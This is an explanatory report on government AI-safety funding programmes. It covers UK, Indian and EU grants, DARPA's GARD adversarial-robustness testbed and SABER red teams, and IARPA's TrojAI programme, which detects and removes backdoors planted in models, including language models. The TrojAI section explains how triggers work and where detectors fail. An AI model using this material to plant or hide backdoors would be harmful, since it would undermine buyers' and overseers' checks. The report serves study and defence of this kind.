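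Applicants also had to propose research that would not otherwise take place. This is the additionality test, which the funder applies before the award, when it has little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement website, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025. AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners.

### India: five projects from 400 proposals

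IndiaAI, the agency that runs India's national AI mission, funds assurance work under the heading "Safe and Trusted AI". It opened a second round in December 2024 and announced the results ten months later, in the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). A committee chose five projects from more than 400 proposals.

Such a low success rate means that applicants spend a lot of time on proposals that fail. If each unsuccessful team spent only five working days on its proposal, together they spent about 2,000 days, or roughly nine years of one person's work. The five winners were also not necessarily the best, because with so few places a committee probably has to reject many proposals that it cannot tell apart from the ones it accepts.

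Three of the five projects detect deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI. One also covers forged signatures, and its team includes the Himachal Pradesh state forensic service, which could use the finished tool in its casework. A fourth measures gender bias in language models for farming.

The fifth is Anvil, a tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Globals ITES, a company, and IIIT Dharwad, a technical institute, are to build it for language models and other generative AI. It could be useful in almost any critical sector, but its developers have not yet released anything that others can test, and the announcement gives no release date, test results or users. To show that Anvil works, they could run it on models with known weaknesses and publish how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

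In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that eight responsible-AI projects were under way, on subjects such as removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, reducing bias and protecting privacy. Adding the five second-round projects would bring the total to 13. The magazine described further projects, including some on deepfake detection and stress testing, as still under evaluation, so it is unclear how many second-round winners had started work five months after the announcement.

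The portfolio covers critical sectors only indirectly, because IndiaAI organised its call by technique. Detecting cloned voices could help a bank prevent fraud, and a penetration test could help a hospital that uses a chatbot. But none of the five second-round projects is specifically about hospitals, power grids, aircraft or railways. Someone would still have to show that the tools work on those sectors' systems and data, and the call does not appear to fund that.

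### The EU: larger and longer projects

The EU's SecureAI call, part of its Horizon Europe research programme, funds fewer, larger projects. *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, gives a budget of €21.2 million for four or five projects of about three years each, or about €4.2 million to €5.3 million per project. That is enough to employ a large team, build a prototype and test it with users.

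The text is also narrower than the UK's. Applicants choose their methods, but their results should contribute to three outcomes that the EU has already set:

1. Models that withstand attack. The suggested techniques include adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it.
2. Better ways to detect training data that somebody has manipulated or contaminated, for example by tracing where the data came from.
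3. Ways to train and use models without exposing private data, particularly in government and business.

Applicants must also take account of the EU's AI Act. Because all the projects work towards the same outcomes, the funder should find it easier to compare them than AISI would with 20 projects on 20 subjects. RVO's summary does not mention testing defences against adaptive attacks, which have defeated many published defences, and it does not require a trial in a particular critical sector. A team could therefore deliver a defence that does well in its own tests without putting it through a harder one.

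The call closed on 15 September 2026, so it has no results yet. A three-year project that starts in mid-2027 would finish in mid-2030, and by then its users may have replaced the models it was meant to protect.

Earlier Horizon Europe projects funded under a different heading plan to run trials in critical sectors. The EU agency HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes six of them. TRUMAN is developing protection against attacks on security, privacy and fairness, and plans to test it in settings that include finance and health care. FAITH is developing a method for assessing trustworthiness in seven fields, including transport and health care, and TURING plans to apply its models of physical systems to nuclear energy. In June 2026, HaDEA described all of these tests as future work.

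| Call | Proposals | Projects | Money per project | Length | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Up to £200,000 | About 1 year | Some papers and code |
| UK Challenge Fund | Not announced | Not announced | £50,000–£200,000 | Varies | Closed; no list of winners found |
| IndiaAI, second round | Over 400 | 5 | Not announced | Not announced | Projects selected; no released tools found |
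| EU SecureAI | Not announced | 4–5 expected | About €4.2–5.3 million | About 3 years | Closed to applications |

### Who pays for the second stage

The case for many small grants is that they raise the chance of at least one success. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing a method worth scaling up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 projects succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 23% for five projects. If the funder split the same total among five larger projects, each would need about an 18.5% chance of success to match the 64%.

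Which design is better therefore depends on how much a larger grant improves a project's chances of success. A team can interview nurses about an AI tool for £200,000, and four times the money might add little. A larger grant would make more difference to a project that tests the tool in ten hospitals, because a team that can afford only one hospital may learn nothing about distribution shift. Assuming that projects succeed or fail independently also overstates the case for small grants. If ten projects all rely on the same language model, replacing that model could make all ten out of date at once.

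The calculation also leaves out what happens after a project succeeds. If only one promising method in five gets the money to continue, each project's chance of leading to a scaled-up method drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one from 20 projects drops from 64% to 18%. The government would need to fund about 100 projects to get back to 64%, and paying for the second stage is likely to be much cheaper.

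When the UK's AISI announced the programme in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), it said it would later invite bids for "more substantial proposals". *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives one goal of the first phase as finding remedies that AISI could promote in later phases. After the first £4 million, the fund had £4.5 million left, enough for four grants of about £1 million. AISI does not appear to have opened the second phase.

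Larger grants have gone to a different subject, research into making advanced AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, backed by governments, companies and charities, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in this area, with up to £1 million for each. It is a poor fit for a team that wants to test a clinical tool in more hospitals. AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expects to offer further academic grants.

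If a UK prototype gets no second grant, the licence terms still keep its software available. The more likely problem is that nobody maintains it after the researcher who wrote the code moves to another job, while the models keep changing. The Leeds team's first experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, so an operator with a newer model would have to repeat them before relying on the results. If keeping a tool up to date took a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs £80,000 a year, it would cost £20,000 a year. That is a tenth of the largest seed grant, but a one-year grant has no budget for it after the first year.

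A company could sell the tool, but an open-source licence lets competitors offer the same software, so the company would have to earn its money from support or from running the tests. Projects have better prospects when their members already have a use for the result, as HSE does with research on major hazards and the Himachal Pradesh forensic service does with forged signatures. These organisations have staff and budgets that continue after the grant. The UK call encouraged teams to include industry and civil society, but did not require them to name an organisation that would run the finished tool. Asking for one on the application form would take little effort, although it would put early research that has no obvious user yet at a disadvantage.

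## Programmes that set attackers against defenders

DARPA organised GARD so that researchers would not judge their own results, as they often do under open grants. It paid some teams to defend machine-learning systems and another to build the platform for attacking them, while a separate government evaluator ran the tests. GARD's funding was due to end in 2024, so there is already some evidence of what happened to its tools afterwards.

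DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced the programme with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Earlier defences protected against attacks their designers had chosen but remained vulnerable to others. DARPA wanted defences that could handle the many attacks possible in a given situation.

### How GARD divided the work

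The solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes a 48-month programme with three kinds of team:

- Theory teams study why models are vulnerable and how well any defence could protect them.
- Defence teams develop working algorithms. DARPA called this part the heart of the programme.
- One evaluation team builds a testbed, which is a common platform for running attacks against defences. It also supplies the attacks, and some existing defences for comparison.

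An organisation could apply for any of these roles, but DARPA would not give the evaluation work to one chosen for theory or defence. The government evaluator devised the scenarios and ran them on the testbed. This separation matters because a team that tests its own defence can easily choose an attack that the defence happens to stop, even unintentionally. The defence teams could still suggest scenarios, and they received ample notice of each evaluation, so they could prepare for the particular test.

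Each scenario had its own threat model. Some attackers knew little about the system, some could send it inputs and see its outputs, and some had full knowledge of it. At least one scenario in each phase took place in the physical world, where an attacker alters an object instead of a digital file. All defence teams worked on still images, and each also chose sound, video or both.

DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. GARD therefore offers little to a hospital whose new scanner produces slightly different images. DARPA also excluded military systems and data, because it regarded the programme as basic research.

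### How GARD measured success

Two ratios served as the main measures. Both use accuracy figures from the same scenario:

- N is the accuracy of the undefended model when nobody attacks it.
- P is its accuracy under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with what the existing defence achieves:

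DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 95% to 5%. An existing defence brings it back to 45%, and a new one to 65%. The new defence has a DFOM of 60/90, or 0.67, and a DIBD of 60/40, or 1.5. For still images, these scores would meet the first-phase targets but miss both second-phase targets.

| Phase | Length | What the scenarios add | Image targets (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video targets (DFOM / DIBD) |
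|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor at a time | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors, combined attacks, attackers who can query the system | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together, attackers with full knowledge | Above 0.95 / 3 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

The later DIBD targets can be met only if the existing defence is weak. In the example, a perfect defence would bring accuracy back to only 95%, for a DIBD of 90/40, or 2.25, so no defence could reach 3. A score above 3 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and the sound and video target of 100 requires one that recovers less than 1%. Such targets made some sense in 2019, when researchers had done little work on sound and video, but they would become unreachable once somebody built a moderately good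 defence to compare with.

Neither ratio includes the defended model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Any loss of that accuracy would affect an operator every day, even without an attack. DARPA also intended to consider other measures, including computing time, energy use and false alarms, and it recognised that a defence could meet a target and still be too resource-intensive to use. DARPA's public page on GARD gives no scores against these targets.

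### The tools

DARPA (2021) released four sets of resources to the public while GARD was still running. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, described the intended users in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is for developers, who can use its standard attacks and defences while they build a system. Armory, the testbed, is for people who test a finished system, including one their organisation has bought.

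IBM created ART before GARD began, and GARD "made it better", according to Draper in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. DARPA paid for further datasets and evaluation methods. Two Six Technologies built Armory on top of ART so that testers could run ART's attacks without rewriting them for each new defence.

APRICOT is a dataset for research on adversarial patches, which are physical patterns that cause object-detection software to miss or mislabel what a camera sees. It gives laboratories shared material to work with. If each laboratory made and photographed its own patches, differences in lighting, distance and cameras could make the results hard to compare. DARPA says users can also project items into a scene in three dimensions.

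The fourth resource is training material from Google Research. It contains "test dummies", DARPA's term for defences that look plausible but that the material's developers know are broken. Students evaluate a dummy, find out why it fails and learn to avoid the same mistake in their own work. A common mistake is to assume that a defence against one attack will also stop a slight variation on it.

### One Armory evaluation, from scenario to score

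An Armory test of speech recognition shows how this works in practice. The documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, an index entry for the original software, describes the procedure:

1. The tester chooses a scenario and prepares a configuration file for the run. The model and data can come from Armory's own collection or from elsewhere.
2. Armory starts a container, a self-contained software environment, so that another tester can repeat the run with the same versions of everything.
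3. The software tests the model under the conditions in the file. Because attacks and defences all follow ART's format, the tester can replace one and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged.
4. Armory saves the results and removes the container.

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* reports results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text model. In one test, which used 1,000 recordings, the attacker tried to cause any error at all. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so a lower score is better.

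| | Unaltered recordings | Recordings under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| With the defence | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The defence made the model worse in both conditions. If one minus the word error rate stands in for accuracy, N is 0.90, P is 0.73 and M is 0.64, which gives a DFOM of about −0.53, compared with zero for a defence that has no effect.

The result also depends on how much the attacker may change the audio. At the smallest of three limits on those changes, the attack had no measurable effect, and the error rate stayed at 0.10 without the defence and 0.13 with it. Under a different attack, tested on only 100 recordings, the defence raised the error rate from 0.46 to 0.53. A buyer told only that the product "includes a defence against audio attacks" would not know about these results.

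Armory makes such comparisons easier to repeat, but it does not show whether the attack was strong enough. A weak attack will make a defence look more robust than it is, however many times the test is repeated.

### Why defences lose their reported strength

Most attacks available to researchers are older than the defence being tested, so they were not designed to overcome it. The defence may stop them in ways that an attacker who knew how it worked could get around. In that case, the published score measures protection only against attackers who do not change their methods.

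In the earlier example, the new defence held accuracy at 65% under attack. Suppose another researcher adapts the attack to the new defence and brings accuracy down to 20%, while staying within the same threat model. The DFOM falls from 0.67 to 0.17. If the existing defence still holds accuracy at 45%, the DIBD falls from 1.5 to 0.38, so the new defence is worse than the one it was meant to replace.

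The AutoAttack re-tests found inflated scores for many published image classifiers, and in 2025 Rando and colleagues still regarded the problem of small image alterations as largely unsolved. GARD's rules also left room for inflated scores, because the solicitation limited the programme to published attacks and prohibited teams from developing new ones to advance their research. The evaluation team added attacks as other researchers published them, and could adapt them to a scenario, for example to make them work in the physical world. But only adapting an attack to a particular defence shows how that defence would stand up to someone who had studied it.

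The rule kept the money on defences and let every team face attacks that others could inspect and repeat. The final-phase scenarios also included attackers with full knowledge of the system. But a good GARD score still cannot show how a defence would do against an attack published, or designed specially for it, a year later.

Draper did not expect any single defence to work for ever, so he hoped developers would connect their systems to ART and install better defences as they became available, much as computer users install security updates. This could shorten the time between discovering an attack and responding to it, but it would not help against attacks that defenders had not discovered.

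A sound theory could go further and establish limits on what any attacker can achieve. In encryption, engineers can use the length of a key to judge how secure a system is. Draper said in 2023 that AI had no equivalent and that practice was ahead of theory. GARD was therefore still well short of its first objective about a year before its funding was due to end.

### What people still used in 2026

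DARPA program managers serve no more than five years, and the agency normally leaves a subject once it thinks others can continue the work. It could hand GARD over in two ways, by giving the tools to the rest of the Pentagon and by building a public community around them.

In 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported on the first route. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the agency had given "some of those tools and capabilities" to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the whole department adopt AI. The office could adapt them to military needs. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the programme was finishing. Turek did not specify which tools the office received, and it is unclear whether its staff use them in 2026. A web page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's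 office for operational testing, also lists all four GARD resources. This makes them easier for military testers to find, but a listing is weaker evidence of use than a test report or a purchasing rule.

Two Six has told outside users to stop using the original Armory software. Ecosyste.ms lists its last change as 19 January 2024 and records more than 2,000 changes by 27 contributors. Releases had followed the programme's evaluation rounds, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a version named for "Eval 7", so there was much less reason to update the software after the rounds stopped.

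Two Six rebuilt the software as a simpler library. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a US Army contract helped to pay for it, so DARPA was no longer the only funder. The new version focuses on attacks on a trained model's inputs. Attacks on training data, which GARD also covered, were planned for later. Three people made 73 changes in one recent year. As of September 2025, the latest change Ecosyste.ms had recorded was from 14 July.

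Very few people seem to download it, though. An earlier count found 61 downloads in a month, and in May 2026 depscope's *armory-library* showed three in a week. The available version, 24.6.1, probably dates from June 2024, since a release from October 2023 was numbered 23.10.4. These counts would exclude users who copy the software directly from its public repository, so they may miss some military use. Even so, they show little sign of the active international community Draper had hoped for.

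ART has done much better, with 27,716 downloads in the 30 days to 20 June 2026 (pepy.tech, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*). Many may have come from automated systems that reinstall the toolbox whenever a developer changes some code, so the number of users is unknown, but the gap between the two tools is too large for these reinstalls to explain fully.

The toolbox's developers also kept updating it for a time. NewReleases' *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* describes a release that added newer object-detection models and a way to measure robustness with generative AI, and dropped support for two old software frameworks. The latest release dates from July 2025, and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* records a later code change on 12 December 2025.

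NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported in May 2026 that a security flaw affects ART versions up to 1.20.1, the latest release. *CVE-2026-31229* (2026), the software company Red Hat's record of the same flaw, still listed no fixed version on 8 July. A test laboratory that wants to use ART would have to deal with the flaw first, and may need its own engineers to do so.

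It is unclear whether anyone still maintains APRICOT or the training material. A fixed set of images needs less maintenance than a program, and a lesson about a broken defence can remain useful for years. But APRICOT concerns object detectors, so even if it were well maintained, an organisation that mainly uses language models would gain little from it.

Supporters of public test programmes sometimes claim that evaluation practice outlasts the defences it was built to score. There is good reason to expect this, because an old attack remains useful as a minimum check. A model that fails it is vulnerable whatever newer attacks can do, whereas an old defence that fails against a new attack may have no use left. Passing the old check means less over time, so someone must keep adding new attacks.

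GARD supports the claim only in part. Armory, the tool the programme built specifically for evaluation, had few visible users two years after the funding was due to end. ART survived, but it contains defences as well as attacks, and download figures cannot show which people use. ART also had advantages that did not come from DARPA. IBM started it and, according to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, moved it there in July 2020, when GARD was less than a year old. This gave ART a host that did not depend on the programme. A funder who wants a test method to last could therefore learn at least as much from where ART was hosted as from what it does.

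### SABER: red teams for systems in the field

GARD excluded military systems, so it did not establish how much harm its attacks could do to equipment in use. DARPA says the operational security risks of battlefield AI are still largely unknown because researchers have usually tested attacks in simulation or under well-controlled physical conditions. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is intended to build a model red team that can assess battlefield AI in more realistic conditions.

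SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed capability for doing this with AI systems that the armed forces already use. He also said that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary might combine different attacks to cause real harm. GARD also planned to combine attacks, but it mainly measured how they changed a model's accuracy. DARPA's solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, calls for an assessment of the attacks' operational impact.

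A system's average accuracy can be a poor measure of how serious its errors are. If a drone's camera software misses a vehicle in one frame of video and finds it in the next, the error may not matter. If it misses the same vehicle for ten seconds, the drone may fly past it, even though the software's average accuracy over an hour hardly changes. A low accuracy score can also make the danger look greater than it is if a second sensor or a human operator would catch the mistake.

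SABER covers autonomous ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. In answers to applicants, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) explains that contractors from three parts of the programme will form the red team. A fourth group will give them details of the vehicles at the start and again after the exercises are planned. The red team should therefore know a good deal about its targets, as an adaptive attacker would.

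AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, reports that the programme should last about two years in four stages, with three-quarters of that time for building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, dates an award to the defence company BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts that contract at $3.9 million. DARPA does not appear to have published any assessments yet, and might keep detailed findings secret because they would help an adversary.

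DARPA also wants SABER to establish a way of running red teams that can continue after the programme ends. This will be harder to hand over than a software library, because much of what a red team knows leaves with its members. If a permanent team had ten specialists who each cost $250,000 a year, it would spend $2.5 million a year on salaries, before paying for any vehicles or test sites. The whole BAE contract would cover those salaries for about 19 months. Some part of the armed forces would have to take on the team's costs when DARPA leaves.

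## Testing on hidden data: the TrojAI programme

An attacker who tampers with a model before its buyer receives it can plant a trojan, also called a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the trojan. *TrojAI*, a programme page from IARPA, the research agency that serves US intelligence, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. A trojan could make it label anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian.

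IARPA wanted to know whether software could detect trojans in a finished model. It called for proposals in May 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase to cover more kinds of AI and to look for ways to remove trojans as well as detect them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. The programme's managers, evaluators and research teams wrote it, so its claims about impact are their assessment of their own work.

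Four organisations led the research: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Universities, including Purdue and Indiana, worked with them. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

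The detectors had to work on finished models because many organisations buy or download models and never see the training data. Methods for cleaning that data were mostly outside the programme.

### How a test round worked

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of task. A typical detection round had six steps:

1. The evaluators train hundreds of models for a task, such as recognising traffic signs, and plant trojans in about half of them.
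2. They divide the models into training, test and holdout sets. They publish the training set and keep the other two secret.
3. Each team writes a detector, a program that examines a model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. The team packages the detector in a software container.
4. NIST runs the detector on the test set, on a machine with no network connection.
5. The score appears on a public leaderboard, and the team can improve its detector and submit it again, roughly every 12 hours.
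6. The evaluators run some detectors on the holdout set, to check whether repeated submissions have fitted them to the test set.

The test and holdout sets are hidden from developers, who therefore cannot fit their methods to them. NIST kept the test models rather than sending them to the teams and asking for answers, which would have been simpler but would have let researchers examine difficult models by hand. A buyer with hundreds of models to check needs a tool that works without its inventors.

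This requirement made the software harder to write, because research code often needs its author's help to run. NIST gave the teams a sample program to build on and a small trial server for finding faults. To receive an official score, a detector also had to follow a standard format and be able to retrain itself on a new set of models, so others could, in principle, use it after the programme.

Building fair test models was difficult too. If a badly trained model keeps mistaking one traffic sign for another, a detector may report that ordinary error as a trojan. The evaluators therefore tried to make every model accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. They also trained many of the trojaned models to ignore the trigger except on one class of object, so that a detector could not succeed just by testing whether the model reacted to an odd patch. False alarms remained a major problem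 throughout the programme.

The rounds used 19,264 models in total. The evaluators left out another 28,235, about 59% of all the models they trained, because these models failed a quality check or were surplus.

Over time, the evaluators released fewer training models, to encourage detectors that work with little data. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, while the first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12.

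### Scoring a detector

At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector for putting a low probability on the right answer. For N models, where yᵢ is 1 if model i contains a trojan and 0 if it is clean, and pᵢ is the detector's probability of a trojan:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Lower is better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345.

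The programme later switched to ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

**Example – two detectors, six models (invented figures)**

| Model | Contains a trojan? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.08 |
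| 3 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | No | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 5 | No | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 6 | No | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Detectors A and B rank the models in the same order. Of the nine possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, both rank eight correctly and reverse only models 3 and 4, so each has an AUC of 0.89. But A has a cross-entropy of 0.41, while B's is 1.37, which is much worse than guessing.

This is why the programme changed its measure to AUC. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right about which models had trojans but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent a lot of time adjusting those probabilities instead of improving detection. But a buyer cannot tell from AUC what score should count as an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, detector A finds two of the three trojans and raises one false alarm, while B finds none.

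AUC also doesn't depend on how rare trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. When half the models contain trojans, as in most TrojAI rounds, nine out of ten alarms are correct. But if a company scanned 10,000 downloaded models, of which ten contained trojans, the detector would catch nine and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Real trojans may be at least that rare. When researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from public collections, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. A detector with an excellent score in the programme could therefore have limited use for routine screening unless a second method checked its alarms.

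### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis examines the numbers inside a model, called its weights, without running the model. A team computes summary figures for each layer, such as the average, largest and smallest weights, and uses them to train a second, much simpler program to tell clean models from trojaned ones. The approach is quick. In a round on detecting malicious PDF files, it took about ten minutes to check all the models, with an AUC of 0.99.

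However, it needs many labelled models that resemble the one under inspection. It also becomes less effective as models grow, because a large model has many weights that contribute little, and small changes spread across them are hard to distinguish from normal variation. It also produces only a probability, so a buyer who wanted to confront a supplier would have no trigger to show.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer when applied to many different inputs. If the detector finds a change that is unusually small and reliable, it reports a trojan, and others can check the recovered pattern as evidence.

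The search takes far more computing than weight analysis. For object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early. The search also assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A trigger that changes the colour of the whole picture, for example, breaks that assumption.

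The table compares reported AUC scores from five rounds.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

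The two object-detection rounds help explain the pattern. In August 2022 all the models came from two designs and one set of pictures, so a program trained on some of them could recognise the others. The February 2023 round used more designs and several sets of pictures. The score for weight analysis fell to 0.75, and another version of it, which had scored 0.96 in the earlier round, did little better than guessing. The score for trigger inversion fell much less. A buyer who receives models from many suppliers faces conditions closer to those of the February 2023 round.

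Neither approach did well on network traffic, and neither guaranteed a good result on other data. In the image round of February 2021, with 288 test models, trigger-inversion detectors from SRI and Purdue reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90, and both met the cross-entropy target. Indiana's reached only 0.61, with a cross-entropy of 1.35. A month later, in a round with 504 test models that classified text as positive or negative, Indiana reached an AUC of 0.95 and Purdue 0.94.

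Peraton and Indiana suggest using weight analysis to pick out suspicious models, then trigger inversion to check them. This would take less computation than running trigger inversion on every model and would remove many of the false alarms, but it would miss any trojan that weight analysis failed to detect.

### What the hidden data could not prevent

A detector can do well in a competition but be of little use outside it. The evaluators used the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 to test for two ways this might happen.

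The first check was for overfitting, in which a detector memorises the models it has seen. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from Purdue's team did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout sets. The team's next submission did better on the hidden sets and met the target, although the training results alone would have made it look worse than the earlier three.

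The evaluators also compared scores on the test and holdout sets. A team that submits often enough can learn about the test set from its scores, without seeing any of the models. Its detectors would then do much better on the test set than on the holdout set. The evaluators found no such gap in the submissions they examined, so keeping the test set secret worked, at least for those submissions.

Testing on hidden data did not stop detectors from becoming too specialised. When the evaluators ran detectors on models from other image rounds, many did badly. Arm's detectors did well in December 2020 but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well in their own round but poorly on the two earlier ones. Some of the Purdue team's February detectors did better, working well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December.

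These failures are quite serious because all three rounds involved the same basic task. The hidden models in a round came from the same process as the published ones, with the same kinds of trigger and similar pictures, so a detector could learn the regularities of that process without memorising any model. Hidden data therefore protects against fitting to particular test items, but evaluators can find out whether a detector has fitted to the design of the test only by changing how they build the items.

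Even a large round covers very little of what an attacker or a developer might do. Reese and colleagues analysed around 300 models from the February 2021 round, but they estimate that the settings the evaluators could vary allow about 900 million.

Moving a technique to another kind of AI was harder still. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do a lot of new work even when they kept the same general idea. SRI had more success within reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Its detector for simple navigation games scored 0.99 in one game and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in a new version. But the two games were similar, so the result is little evidence of how well a detector would transfer from a game to, for example, a power-grid controller.

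### Natural trojans

Some models had weaknesses that behaved like trojans although nobody had planted them. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much as they would a planted trigger.

Natural patterns cause false alarms because trigger inversion finds patterns that change a model's answer, whatever their origin. Purdue's team developed a method called Ex-Ray to distinguish natural patterns from planted trojans. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a face-recognition model mistake Ann for Beth. Ex-Ray compares the internal features the pattern activates with those the model normally uses to tell them apart. If the pattern mostly reproduces a real difference, such as the shape of Beth's glasses, it is probably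 natural. If it relies on something unrelated to either face, a planted trojan is more likely. Adding this check raised the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

A diagnostic model that reacts to a scanner's label instead of the patient's lungs is dangerous whether or not anyone intended the fault, so a hospital would be wrong to dismiss the alarm as false. But the hospital's next step depends on the cause. After sabotage, it should stop trusting the supplier. If the model learned a natural shortcut, the fault will probably return when an honest supplier retrains the model on the same data.

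This finding may also make the programme's methods more widely useful. Reese and colleagues say that some of them can help to find and fix shortcuts. Shortcuts are common, whereas planted trojans seem to be rare, so developers might pay for this help even if they would never pay to look for sabotage.

### Removing a trojan

Throwing away every suspicious model would be expensive, so in 2024 the programme ran two rounds on removal, which it calls mitigation. The evaluators gave each team's software a model, took back the repaired version and tested it with and without the trigger. They scored the result with a measure called fidelity:

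fidelity = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ × A₁ / A₀

S is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and A is accuracy on ordinary inputs. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark values before and after the repair. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 18% afterwards, while accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The repair has removed 80% of the trojan's effect and kept 90% of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A repair that removed the trojan completely but cut accuracy to 65% would get the same score, as would one that left accuracy unchanged but let the trigger work 25% of the time. An airport and an online shop might reasonably choose different repairs, so a buyer needs to see both parts of the score.

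On images, SRI reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for a simple method that deletes suspect parts of the model. SRI's software compares the model's internal response to each new input with its responses to 300 reference pictures, and corrects the response if it looks wrong. The trigger still worked about 7% of the time. SRI had trained the software on 288 models from an earlier TrojAI round, half of them with trojans, so the attacks in the test were similar to those in the training data. In a separate test, using reference pictures from a different source raised the trigger's success rate from 18% to 29%.

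Results on large language models were much weaker. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. One entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

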